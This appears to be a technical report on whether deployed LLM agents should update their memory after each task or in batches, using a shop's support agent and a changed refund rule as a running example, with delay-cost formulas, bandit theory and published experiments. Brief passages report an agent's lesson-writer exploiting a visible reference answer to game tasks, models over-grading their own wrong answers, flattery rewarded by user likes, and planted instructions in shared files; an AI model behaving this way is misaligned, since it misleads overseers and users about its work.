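# When a deployed AI agent should update its memory: after each task or in batches

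## What does a deployed agent update, and at what moments can it do so?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling a tool, such as a search engine or a payments system, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Its developer usually leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged after deployment, and a model with fixed weights begins every task in the same state. If the agent mishandles a request on Monday, it will therefore tend to mishandle the same request on Tuesday, unless something outside the model carries information from one task to the next.

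A memory store can do this. It is text outside the model that later tasks can read. Software first records the trajectory, meaning the full record of one task: the agent's actions, what it observed and the outcome. The agent, or a separate program, then writes some text to the store on the basis of that trajectory. When a later task arrives, a search picks out entries that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The weights have not moved, but the model reads different input and so acts differently. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the loop into two equations:

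$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (such as a customer's message or a tool's reply), $M_t$ is the memory at that step, $R$ is retrieval from that memory, $g_t$ is the agent's current goals and $a_t$ is the action. The model $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, which have no time index because they don't change. After acting, the agent receives feedback $o_t$ and perhaps a reward-like signal $r_t$, and the update function $U$ produces the next state of the memory. Du adds that in a well-designed system, $U$ summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes, as well as appending. $U$ runs at every step in this notation, but a real system can also run it once per task or once a night.

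A change to memory is an edit to text, so it can take effect with the next task that reads it, and a person can inspect or undo it. Changing the weights requires a training run, which is expensive, can degrade what the model already did well, and leaves no entry a person could read or delete.

### A support agent and a changed refund rule

Suppose a customer-support agent for an online shop handles 200 tasks a day, 20 of which depend on the shop's refund rule. This morning the shop cut the time limit for refunds on damaged goods from 30 days after delivery to 14, but nobody told the agent. Its memory still holds the old rule, and it first sees evidence of the new one when the payments system rejects a refund or a member of staff corrects a reply. If tasks come in evenly round the clock, the agent gets one about every seven minutes and a refund task every 72 minutes.

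In a well-run shop, somebody would edit the policy file, and that might solve the problem. *Memory*, a developer guide from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, recommends this approach. Organisation policies are typically read-only for the agent, and the developer's own code fills them in. One reason is security, since a customer who can influence a shared file can plant instructions in it. The example is about a shop where the file is out of date, or where the change is one that nobody writes down, such as a payments system starting to reject an old order number format.

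Whose memory the agent updates also matters. LangChain distinguishes user memory, which belongs to one person, from agent memory, which all callers share. Its example of agent memory is a support agent learning an escalation path. A refund rule also belongs in shared memory, because if the agent saves the 14-day limit only under the customer whose refund failed, the next customer gets the old answer.

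### Records and lessons, facts and procedures

After the failed refund, an episodic record or a lesson could go into the store. An episodic record is all or part of the trajectory as it happened, such as "The payments system rejected a refund 21 days after delivery." A lesson is a rule, summary or procedure that a person or system infers from one or more trajectories, such as "The refund limit is now 14 days." This lesson goes beyond the evidence, because a single rejection at 21 days is equally consistent with a 20-day limit or an expired card. Both records and lessons can be incomplete or unrepresentative, but a lesson can also be a bad inference.

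Lessons divide further into facts and procedures. The distinction comes from psychology, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) brought it into the design of language agents. CoALA separates episodic memory (earlier experience), semantic memory (knowledge about the world) and procedural memory (how the agent does things). Du illustrates the split with a support agent that handles returns. Each return request is an episodic record. After hundreds of them, the agent might arrive at a semantic rule about which customers qualify for an express replacement. A stored script for processing a return is procedural. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates factual memory, which holds knowledge from dealings with users and the environment, from experiential memory, which improves the agent's problem-solving.

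Facts and episodes should also age differently. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* puts both in long-term memory but, according to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026), gives them no separate rules for updating or decay. A fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, whereas an experience can fade unless the system has turned it into something durable. The agent should therefore drop the shop's 30-day rule as soon as good evidence contradicts it, rather than gradually reduce its weight over a month.

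Updating procedures is riskier than updating facts, because a wrong fact about refunds spoils only refund tasks, while a wrong step in the script for opening a conversation affects all 200 tasks a day. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* rates writing to procedural memory as significantly riskier than writing to other kinds of memory, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Procedural memory in that paper means the agent's code and weights, which deployed agents seldom rewrite; LangChain reports that agents more commonly modify their own prompts. Updating procedures is still very tempting. Broekhuizen (2026), in the LangChain article *How To Give Your Agent Memory*, credits procedural memory with many of the most visible improvements in agent behaviour.

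Software doesn't always separate records from lessons. *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications*, LangChain's documentation for its LangMem library, describes a template for an "episode" with a field for what happened and why it worked. The "why" is an inference, so by the definitions above such an episode is partly a lesson.

### Recording, inferring, releasing

Updating memory involves three steps: recording evidence, turning it into a lesson, and making the lesson available to tasks. A system can record evidence immediately and postpone the other two steps.

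Suppose the payments system rejects a refund at 9:10 and the trajectory is in the log a second later. At noon, a job reads the morning's log and infers the 14-day limit. A member of staff approves the new entry at 14:00. The shop therefore had the evidence for nearly five hours before any task could use it. The staff approval is a gate, which is a test or review that a proposed memory change must pass before tasks can read it. LangChain's hosted agents offer a simple gate in which the run pauses before the write and a person approves, edits or rejects it.

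Hu and colleagues describe agent memory with three operators, none of which has to run at every step. Formation turns raw material from a task into candidate memories, evolution merges those candidates into the store and resolves conflicts, and retrieval fetches entries for a task. Broekhuizen describes a practical version of the same sequence: capturing traces, analysing them, and updating memory. In this version, a trace is evidence, and it becomes memory only once a later run can retrieve its lesson and act on it.

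Many designs record new information immediately and deliberately postpone some or all of the processing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that append raw observations and tool results to a log while they work, and leave the processing to a background worker that runs when the agent is idle. This keeps the agent fast, because logging takes almost no time, whereas extracting facts and resolving conflicts requires further calls to a language model. *All-Mem* (2026) instead writes a new entry immediately, with a short description and a few provisional links to existing entries, and defers splitting, merging and rewriting to an offline phase.

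Du calls storing every interaction verbatim "almost always wrong" because small talk and repeated greetings degrade search. Du also recommends an external store that keeps raw records in full, because repeated summaries lose rare details. An agent can follow both pieces of advice if it keeps the raw records in the log and ordinary tasks do not search that log by default.

An agent may not use an update even after it is released. Hu and colleagues note that some systems retrieve memories only once, when a task begins. In such a system, a conversation that began at 13:55 will still quote the 30-day rule at 14:20. Broekhuizen warns that when the runtime caches prompts or skills, new runs can keep using the old text after the store has the correction. LangChain's hosted agents load one compact memory file into every model call and open other files only on demand, so a refund rule in one of those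 other files helps only if the agent opens that file.

### Four timings

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes learning during a task from learning between tasks. The second category is broad, so this report divides it further, giving four times when the inference can happen.

| Timing | What triggers the write | What it can draw on | Earliest task to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
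| Within a task | An event in the task, such as a rejected refund | The task so far | The same task |
| At task completion | The end of the task | One whole trajectory | The next task to start |
| Every k tasks | A counter | k trajectories together | The first task after the job finishes |
| On a schedule | A clock | All trajectories since the last run | The first task after the job finishes |

A within-task update changes how the agent behaves in its current task. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* describes one system that does this, AdaPlanner, which predicts what feedback each part of its plan should produce. When the actual feedback differs, AdaPlanner revises the whole plan and resumes from an intermediate point. A revised plan can exist only in the context window, the text the model can currently read, and be lost when the task ends. It helps later tasks only if it is also written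 to the store. In Reflexion, an early system, the agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Whether this is a within-task or between-task update depends on whether a retry counts as the same task.

The end of a task is the natural time to update memory for systems that need the outcome before drawing a conclusion. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lists four research systems that update after every interaction: CLIN, Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. Agent Workflow Memory derives reusable workflows from the agent's past actions and adds them to the context of later tasks. In a busy deployment, tasks overlap, and only those that load memory after an update can use it. If two tasks finish together and both edit the same file, the later write can overwrite the earlier one, a conflict that LangChain's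 guide mentions.

The end of a task is not always obvious, since a customer may fall silent and come back ten minutes later. LangChain's *Delayed Background Memory Processing* therefore waits for a quiet period before updating memory. The guide suggests 30 to 60 minutes, and each new message cancels the scheduled update and restarts the wait. The update still covers only one conversation, so it is a delayed after-task update.

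A batch update, by contrast, happens outside any task and reads many trajectories together. The gap between two of them, in hours or in tasks, is the update interval. Much of a batch job's work is consolidation: merging, rewriting or deleting entries so that many records become fewer lessons. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) shows how an update every $k$ sessions can work. New entries go into the memory bank $\mathcal{B}$ as the agent works. After $k$ sessions the consolidator takes a working region $\mathcal{R}$, made up of the entries written during the interval and the older entries that the agent retrieved during it. From these it composes a replacement set $\mathcal{S}$, and the new bank is

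$$\mathcal{B}^\star = (\mathcal{B} \setminus \mathcal{R}) \cup \mathcal{S}$$

The update replaces the region and leaves the rest of the bank unchanged. For the support agent, the region would probably include the new records and the old 30-day rule they contradict, since refund tasks keep retrieving that rule.

An agent can update its memory on a fixed schedule, with no trigger other than the time. In LangChain's example, a second agent runs every six hours, searches the last six hours of conversations and merges what it finds into the memory file. Some products call such jobs "dreaming". The time between runs must equal the length of the search window, because running the job more often processes the same conversations twice and running it less often misses some.

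On an ordinary day, the choice between the two kinds of trigger would make little difference to the shop. With 200 evenly spaced tasks, updating every 50 tasks and updating every six hours both give four updates a day, with about five refund tasks in each batch. On a day with double the traffic, the task-based trigger starts an update every three hours, while the time-based trigger still starts one every six hours, each covering 100 trajectories.

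### "Hot path" and "background"

Practitioners mostly discuss timing in LangChain's terms, which Chase (2024) defined in *Memory for agents*. Updating memory "in the hot path" means that the agent explicitly decides to remember something, usually through a tool call, before it responds. Updating "in the background" means that a separate process updates memory during or after the conversation. LangChain's *Hot Path Quickstart Guide* shows the simplest case of a hot-path update. A user says they prefer dark mode and asks the agent to remember it, and the agent saves a note with a memory tool. In a new conversation, a search of the memory store retrieves the note.

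LangChain claims that memories written in the hot path are available immediately and that the application can tell the user when it saves one. However, the reply is slower, and the agent has to take notes while handling the customer's problem, which may reduce both the number and the quality of the notes. Background writing doesn't delay the reply, keeps memory logic out of the agent's own code and can draw on several conversations together. LangChain also expects it to extract more of what is worth keeping, but the developer has to decide when the process runs, and other conversations lack the new information until it has run. LangChain advises that the hot path is enough for most applications, and that background consolidation can be added if latency or memory quality across many conversations becomes a problem. These are a vendor's reasons, based on the design of its software, and they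 don't establish how large each effect is.

The meanings of "hot path" and "background" have shifted over time. LangChain's *Memory* now uses "hot path" for writing during the conversation and "background" for writing between conversations. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) contrasts the hot path with an offline job over recent traces. Under the 2024 definition, a lesson that a separate process writes as soon as a task ends counts as background, even though the next task can use it. Other uses of "hot path" include that write. This wider sense is more helpful for questions of timing, so a hot-path update here means any memory write made during a task or as it ends, in time for the next task to use it.

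A "background" memory update can run on every message instead of in batches. The sample code in LangChain's *Background Quickstart Guide* runs the memory extractor on each message and waits for it to finish before returning the reply. The code is "background" only in the sense that a separate extractor writes the memory instead of the agent. "Offline" also has two meanings. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers memory inside the model itself, reserves the word for memory that changes only in training, whereas the offline job in Chase's article edits text after training is over.

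## How much does it cost to wait for the next batch?

While an agent waits for a batch update, it goes on making any mistake that the update would correct. Suppose an error recurs $r$ times a day, a batch job starts every $T$ days, and $d$ days pass between the start of the job and the moment when tasks can read the new memory. If the error first appears at a random moment, the next job starts somewhere between 0 and $T$ days later, or $T/2$ days on average. The agent then repeats the error for another $d$ days, so the expected number of repeats is

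$$r\left(\frac{T}{2} + d\right)$$

For the support agent, $r = 20$ if the old refund rule causes errors in all 20 daily refund tasks. With $d$ close to zero, the agent repeats the mistake about 10 times with a nightly batch and 70 times with a weekly one. These figures double if the first error comes just after a batch job has started.

The delay $d$ includes more than the time the model spends reading trajectories. In *All-Mem*, for example, the offline worker edits the memory, then recomputes the search codes of the changed entries and rebuilds the search index. A gate can add far more time. If a staff member approves new entries eight hours after the job starts, the agent makes another 6.7 mistakes, regardless of the update interval.

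| Batch job starts every | Repeats with $d$ near zero | Repeats with approval after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Day | 10 | 16.7 |
| Week | 70 | 76.7 |

When the job runs every six hours, the wait for approval causes nearly three-quarters of the repeats, so the shop would gain more from faster approval than from running the job more often.

Updating memory after each task removes the $T/2$ term and reduces $d$ to the time it takes to write the entry. Even a 60-minute quiet period, the longest LangChain suggests, adds less than one repeat at 20 refund tasks a day.

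The formula assumes that the first batch job to process the error corrects it. If each job catches the error with probability $p$, an average of $(1-p)/p$ jobs miss it first, and each miss adds another $T$ days. With $p = 1/2$, the expected number of repeats rises to 30 for a nightly batch and 210 for a weekly one. A write at task completion can also miss the lesson, but the agent gets another chance at the next failed refund, 72 minutes later, so the same $p$ adds only one repeat on average. In practice, a batch job should have a higher $p$ because it processes all of the day's failed refunds together.

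### Rare errors, bursts and tasks already running

Waiting usually costs little when an error is rare, because the agent is unlikely to repeat it before the next batch. If a customer quotes an old-format order number once a month, an agent that updates its memory weekly repeats that mistake 0.12 times on average before the correction arrives. But if each mishandled order costs the shop £5,000, the wait costs about £580 on average, more than 70 wrong refund answers would cost at £5 each.

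Waiting leads to more repeated mistakes when similar tasks arrive in a burst. Suppose a faulty product brings in all 20 of the day's refund requests within two hours. The daily rate is the same as before, but a nightly job has only a one in twelve chance of starting during the burst. The correction therefore usually comes after the last request, and the agent repeats its first mistake about 18 times on average, out of a possible 19. The formula predicts only 10 because it assumes the tasks are spread evenly over the day.

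If the agent reads memory only when a task begins, tasks already running at the time of an update will also finish with the old text, whether the agent updates after each task or in batches. If tasks last $s$ days, there are about $rs$ of these. That is 0.14 tasks for ten-minute refund conversations at the ordinary pace, 1.7 during the burst, and nearly seven for an agent that starts 20 eight-hour coding tasks a day. Updating after each task is also slow for the coding agent, because the task that exposed the error may run for hours before the agent writes to memory, and other tasks will start with the old memory in the meantime.

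### What learning theory says about delay

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied delayed feedback for decades, mostly through a simplified problem called a bandit (after the slot machine). A learner chooses repeatedly among a few options, or arms. Each arm gives a random reward from a distribution the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. For example, the support agent might have two ways of asking for a photo of damaged goods, one that gets a photo from 80% of customers and another that gets one from 70%.

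Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Over $n$ rounds it is

$$R_n = n\mu^\star - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{a_t}$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. Each use of the worse wording adds 0.1 to the agent's regret.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much regret a delay adds. In the stochastic version of the problem, each arm's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Their bound is then

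$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^\star]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, and $G_i^\star$ is the largest number of results from arm $i$ outstanding at any one time. Like the cost-of-delay formula, the added term multiplies the number of choices made while waiting by the loss from each. If no more than 20 results for the worse wording are ever outstanding at once, the shop loses at most two photos to the delay, however long the agent runs.

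The method behind the bound keeps a queue of results for each arm. An ordinary learning algorithm takes its results from these queues. When it selects an arm whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that arm until a result comes in. This works because results from one arm are interchangeable. If customers never change, for example, a reply from Monday is just as informative on Friday.

Delay does more harm in the adversarial version, where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of a learner, each of which waits for the result of its last choice before choosing again. With $G$ results outstanding, they need $G + 1$ copies, and each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. A regret bound of $f(n)$ over $n$ rounds without delay becomes $(G+1)\,f(n/(G+1))$. In the common case where $f(n)$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$,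 delay multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{G+1}$, or about 4.6 with 20 results outstanding. These are upper bounds, and for the adversarial problem they cite matching lower bounds only where the learner sees the reward every option would have given.

Neither version fits a changed refund rule well, because regret compares the learner with the best single choice in hindsight, and any single answer about the refund limit is wrong either before or after the change. Counting repeats per change is more useful. If the rule changed every 30 days, the shop would handle 600 refund tasks between changes. The agent would get 70 of them (12%) wrong with a weekly batch and 10 (under 2%) with a nightly one.

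### How few batches a bandit learner needs

A second group of results concerns learners that can update only a few times. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat a group of patients and use the results to design the next trial. Their policy tries two arms equally often within a batch, then runs a statistical test. If one arm is clearly better, the policy uses only that arm from then on. If no test has shown a clear difference by the last batch, the policy commits to the arm with the higher average.

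With $m$ batches, the worst-case regret of this policy grows roughly as

$$n^{1/(2-2^{1-m})}$$

For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that gives 464 with two batches, 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 for a learner that updates after every round. Four batches require only three updates, because no rounds follow the last batch, so in this setting three well-timed updates do nearly as well as 10,000.

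*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of arms, showing that about $\log\log n$ batches are necessary and sufficient to match the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. For arms separated by a known minimum gap, about $\log n$ batches are enough. Choosing the batch sizes as results come in helps very little compared with the best schedule fixed in advance. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) also reports that on the order of $\log n$ batches can achieve the best gap-dependent rate, so updating more often can improve regret only by a constant factor.

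The good schedules start with small batches and make each one much larger than the last, so they don't show that a monthly batch is enough for the support agent. With four batches over 10,000 rounds, one of the schedules that Gao and colleagues use would end the batches after roughly 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. At 200 tasks a day, the agent would update after 72 minutes, 12 hours and five days, and then not again for 45 days. This schedule suits a learner facing a new problem that stays the same. If the shop changed its refund rule on day six, the agent would give the wrong answer in 880 refund tasks before the next update on day 50.

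Text memory differs from the bandit model in other ways too. A bandit learner picks from a short, fixed list of options, whereas the lessons an agent might write are open-ended, and the agent may never try the action that would reveal its mistake. Many deployed agents also receive no reliable reward. Bandit feedback consists of numbers, whose average is the same whether the learner adds them one at a time or all at once. But a language model that reads 100 trajectories together may write a different lesson than if it had revised its notes after each one, and the theorems don't account for this difference. The additive penalty for delay carries over best, since it comes from counting the decisions made before the feedback arrives. Frequent early updates also seem reasonable for a newly deployed agent, which has the most to learn in its first days.

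### Experiments on online and offline memory

A direct test would give two agents the same stream of tasks and the same method of writing memory, and vary only how often they update it. Most published comparisons of "online" and "offline" memory also change something else.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, made an early comparison of this kind, using GPT-4 on Mind2Web, a benchmark in which the agent must pick the right page element and action at each step of a web task. In the offline condition, a model read all the training examples for a website in one prompt and wrote a set of workflows, which stayed fixed during the test. In the online condition, the agent began without workflows and took the test tasks one by one. After each task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded, and if so, the system wrote workflows from that trajectory for the next task to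 use. A third condition combined the offline and online workflows. The table gives the share of steps that each version got right, with MindAct, an earlier agent without workflow memory, as the baseline.

| Condition | Websites seen in training | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 36.2% | 30.1% | 18.6% |
| Offline workflows | 45.1% | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Online workflows | 43.6% | 33.9% | 35.5% |
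| Both | 44.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |

Offline memory was slightly better on familiar websites, and online memory was better in new domains. Timing is only one possible reason, because the two agents also learned from different data. The offline agent learned from correct, human-annotated examples. The online agent learned from its own attempts, some of which the judge wrongly accepted, but those attempts were at the test tasks themselves. For new domains, the offline agent received workflows picked at random from all the training domains, so it might have had shopping workflows for a task on a discussion forum.

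Combining offline and online memory didn't add their benefits. On familiar websites, the combined version completed 1.6% of whole tasks, compared with 4.8% for offline memory, 4.0% for online memory and 2.0% for MindAct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the offline workflows made the online ones worse, but with success rates this low, a handful of tasks can change the ranking.

"Offline" in this experiment also means that the memory is built once, before deployment. A nightly job would read the same deployment trajectories as the online version, only later, so it would avoid much of the mismatch between training and test tasks. The experiment is better evidence about where memories should come from than about how long to wait before writing them.

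In the same paper, the online agent's running success rate on the map tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of working websites, rose over about the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. An agent that updated only every 200 tasks would not have improved during that period. The result comes from one website, with no batch-updating agent for comparison.

*DELTAMEM* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of continued updating. An agent first builds a memory on training tasks, then starts the test with that memory either frozen or still updating. For the paper's own system, which stores experience in a tree, the two versions did about equally well on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and the updating version did slightly better on the science tasks of ScienceWorld. But Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies drawn from successes and failures, both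 did worse on ALFWorld when they kept updating. The paper suggests that new workflows conflicted with those already in memory. The frozen version had no later batches, and ALFWorld's rules don't change during a test, so fresh information was of little use.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) removes update timing as a variable. ReasoningBank normally updates its memory after every test task, but the paper has it build its memory once and then freezes it. It learns from the same training trajectories as the competing systems, with the true outcome of each. This setup fairly compares methods of writing memory, and adding a second condition with updates after each task would make it a fair test of timing.

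### What immediate writing costs

Updating memory immediately can take time, require model calls and use some of the agent's attention. In 2024 Chase cited ChatGPT as an example of a system that updates its memory before it replies, but didn't publish a measurement of the added delay.

The length of that delay depends on how much the system reasons about each entry. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) tested this with a memory that places each new record in a tree as it arrives. The memory was best when a language model compared the possible positions for each record. Using a simple numerical measure of similarity instead took about a fifth of the time and roughly a tenth of the tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). A system can therefore write immediately at low cost, but its memory will be less well organised.

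In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tokens used for memory would be more useful elsewhere. They tested three systems that update between tasks: Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and ASI, which writes reusable Python functions. Agents using these systems could take at most 10 steps per task, while the comparison agent had no memory but could take 15. They counted the tokens from every model call, including calls to write, check and retrieve memories, across 655 WebArena tasks and three runs.

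The agent without memory had the highest average success rate with all three models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of tasks and used 73,600 tokens per task, compared with 39.3% and 99,300 for Agent Workflow Memory, 41.0% and 107,300 for ASI, and 39.3% and 82,600 for ReasoningBank. With GPT-5.4-mini, two of the memory systems used slightly fewer tokens than the agent without memory. On a set of office tasks, the agent without memory tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%.

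These results are a serious challenge to updating after every task by default, but they don't show that updating in batches would be better. The comparison agent also read web pages with duplicated text removed, while the memory systems did not, so its extra steps may not explain the whole difference. A batch system would still have to retrieve memories and fit them into the prompt. Quick corrections are most useful when a website's rules change partway through, which doesn't happen in WebArena. Hajimiri and colleagues note that building memory offline spreads its cost over many uses in a stable environment, but that this advantage breaks down when the environment changes.

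They also point out that online memory limits parallel work. If an agent is supposed to learn from each task before starting the next, the tasks have to run in order. The support agent can usually finish a write in the seven minutes it has between tasks, but a company that runs 500 agents at once has to start most of them without the latest lessons.

Evidence is weaker for LangChain's concern that note-taking distracts the agent. The three systems in the token study write memory in separate modules, so the study measures how many tokens the extra calls use but doesn't test their effect on the agent's attention.

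Postponing the work uses extra tokens if tasks read the raw records in the meantime. Letta, a company that builds software for agents with memory, argues that appending raw experience makes the model process the same logs again on every call. If each of the shop's 20 refund tasks reads a 2,000-token trajectory instead of a 20-token lesson, the agent reads nearly 40,000 more tokens a day.

### Doing the work while the agent is idle

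In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much computation an agent can save by thinking ahead. They split mathematics problems into a context, which the model received first, and a question, which came later. In the idle time between them, the model drew inferences from the context and rewrote it in a form that might help with likely questions. It then answered the question from the rewritten context, using much less computation at that point.

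On two sets of problems, this preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens when answering. That shortens the user's wait, but the total cost depends on how many questions share a context. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, but with few questions, preparing cost more than not preparing.

Suppose answering from scratch takes 1,000 tokens, answering after preparation takes 200, and the preparation takes 20,000. Lin and colleagues count a token used at answering time as ten times as expensive as one used while idle, because fast responses need more expensive computing. If an idle-time token costs one unit, an unprepared answer costs 10,000 units. A prepared answer costs 2,000 units plus its share of the 20,000 for preparation, for a total of 4,000 if ten questions share the preparation and 22,000 if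 there is only one. If both kinds of token cost one unit, preparation is more expensive even with ten questions, at 2,200 units per answer against 1,000. Whether preparation saves money therefore depends on the price difference as well as on how many questions reuse it.

Preparation also helped more when the question was easy to predict from the context. With a large budget for answering, the model did slightly better working from the original context, perhaps because the prepared notes contained irrelevant material. Similarly, in a software task that involved finding which files to edit, preparation saved up to about a third of the tokens at low budgets but did worse at high ones. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the size of the savings may differ for current ones.

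In these experiments, the context is already available and correct. The results support moving compute-heavy processing of the shop's policies and logs to quiet hours, because many refund tasks will reuse the output. The experiments don't measure the harm from mistakes an agent makes before those hours.

### When an immediate write pays for itself

The two kinds of cost can go into one inequality. Let $k$ be the cost of one repeated error, $N$ the number of tasks a day that trigger a write, and $D$ the number of days between new errors of this kind. Let $w$ be the cost of an immediate write over and above what a batch job would spend on the same trajectory. Immediate writing is cheaper when

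$$k\,r\left(\frac{T}{2}+d\right) > N\,w\,D$$

The left side is the cost of waiting for one correction, and the right side is the extra cost of all the writes made between one new error and the next. If the support agent writes after each of its 200 daily tasks and meets one such change a month, it makes 6,000 writes for every useful correction. If each write costs an extra penny, immediate writing is cheaper than a nightly batch only when a wrong refund answer costs the shop more than £6, and cheaper than a weekly batch only when it costs more than 86p.

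The agent can lower the threshold by updating its memory less often. If it does so only when the payments system rejects an action or staff correct a reply, perhaps five times a day, the threshold against a nightly batch falls to 15p. A wrong refund answer almost certainly costs a shop more than that, so the price of the model calls is a weak reason to wait when errors are clear and frequent. The inequality assumes that the lesson is right, and one rejected refund isn't enough to be sure of that.

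## How does noisy feedback change the best moment to update?

An agent needs evidence of how a task went before it can learn from the task. When a refund task ends, the support agent can see whether the payments system accepted the refund and how the customer reacted, and a language model can grade the trajectory. Other evidence, such as a reopened ticket, arrives days later. Any of this evidence can be wrong. An agent that updates at once often has only one early signal, while a batch job can compare many.

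### The signals and their errors

Automatic checks, such as software tests or a payments system's response, are usually the most reliable feedback. But a coding agent can pass every test and still break something no test covers, and a payments system can reject a valid refund because of an outage.

An agent can also get a correct answer by a useless method. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent working on GitLab, a site for software projects. In one task, the agent had to find which of the user's repositories had more than 100 stars, and the reference answer was "N/A". The program that wrote lessons had access to this answer and produced a lesson to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although the right answers named repositories. The developers then hid the reference answer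 from the lesson-writing program and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts. With it, the agent solved all three tasks every time, though either change could explain the improvement.

Where no automatic check exists, developers often use a language model to judge whether a task succeeded. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasoningBank* that one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was correct on 72.7% of WebArena's shopping tasks. Their system uses one prompt to extract strategies from successes and another to extract warnings from failures, so if the judge passes a failed task, the model that writes the lessons has to explain why the failed approach worked.

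ReasoningBank uses the same model as agent and judge, so the judge's verdict is close to the agent's opinion of its own work, which tends to be too generous. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored their own wrong answers too highly. An agent that misreads the refund policy while helping a customer will probably misread it again while grading the conversation.

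Users rarely react to responses. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates chatbot users and, drawing on two earlier studies, assumes that 6.5% of responses get a like or dislike and that 86% of these are likes. At that rate, the shop's 200 daily tasks would produce 13 reactions, about two of them dislikes. Even the worst responses in the simulation get a dislike only 15% of the time, so a missing reaction is weak evidence of success. A customer may also dislike a correct refusal or like a flattering answer. Likes that rewarded flattery contributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025.

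A correction from staff contains more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compares an agent that learns only whether it passed or failed with one that also receives the correct actions. After a failure, the first agent may record only what to avoid, because it can't verify what would have worked. Similarly, a support agent can't learn from a rejected refund alone that the new limit is 14 days.

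Reverted code changes and reopened tickets can expose mistakes that passed every earlier check, but they are ambiguous. A team may revert a sound change because it clashed with another one, and a customer may reopen a ticket to ask about something else. If the ticket stays closed, the customer may be satisfied or may have given up. A nightly job will also miss most of these signals unless it returns to old trajectories. If a customer reopens a ticket after three days, for example, the job has already processed the batch containing it.

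### Averaging a noisy number

The trade-off between speed and noise is easiest to see with a number. Suppose the support agent keeps an estimate $m$ of how many days a refund takes to reach a customer's bank. After each refund it observes the actual time $x$ and updates the estimate:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha(x - m)$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest observation. With $\alpha = 1$ the agent replaces its estimate with that observation, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards it.

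If refund times vary independently around a fixed average with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $v$ of the estimate settles where $v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$v = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

The variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2$ for $\alpha = 1$ and about 5% of $\sigma^2$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. If individual refund times have a standard deviation of two days, the estimate has a standard deviation of two days for $\alpha = 1$ and just under half a day for $\alpha = 0.1$.

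The steadier estimate adjusts more slowly when the true average changes. After $n$ observations, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the resulting error remains. With $\alpha = 1$ the error is gone after one refund, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes 22 refunds to remove 90% of it, or just over a day at the shop's usual pace.

A nightly job that averages the day's 20 refunds also reduces the variance to 5%. If the true average changes just after the job runs, the estimate stays wrong until the next night's job removes the whole error. The smoothed estimate starts improving with the first refund and has removed 88% of the error by then. Noise alone is therefore no reason to delay updating a number, because the agent can update immediately and give each observation little weight.

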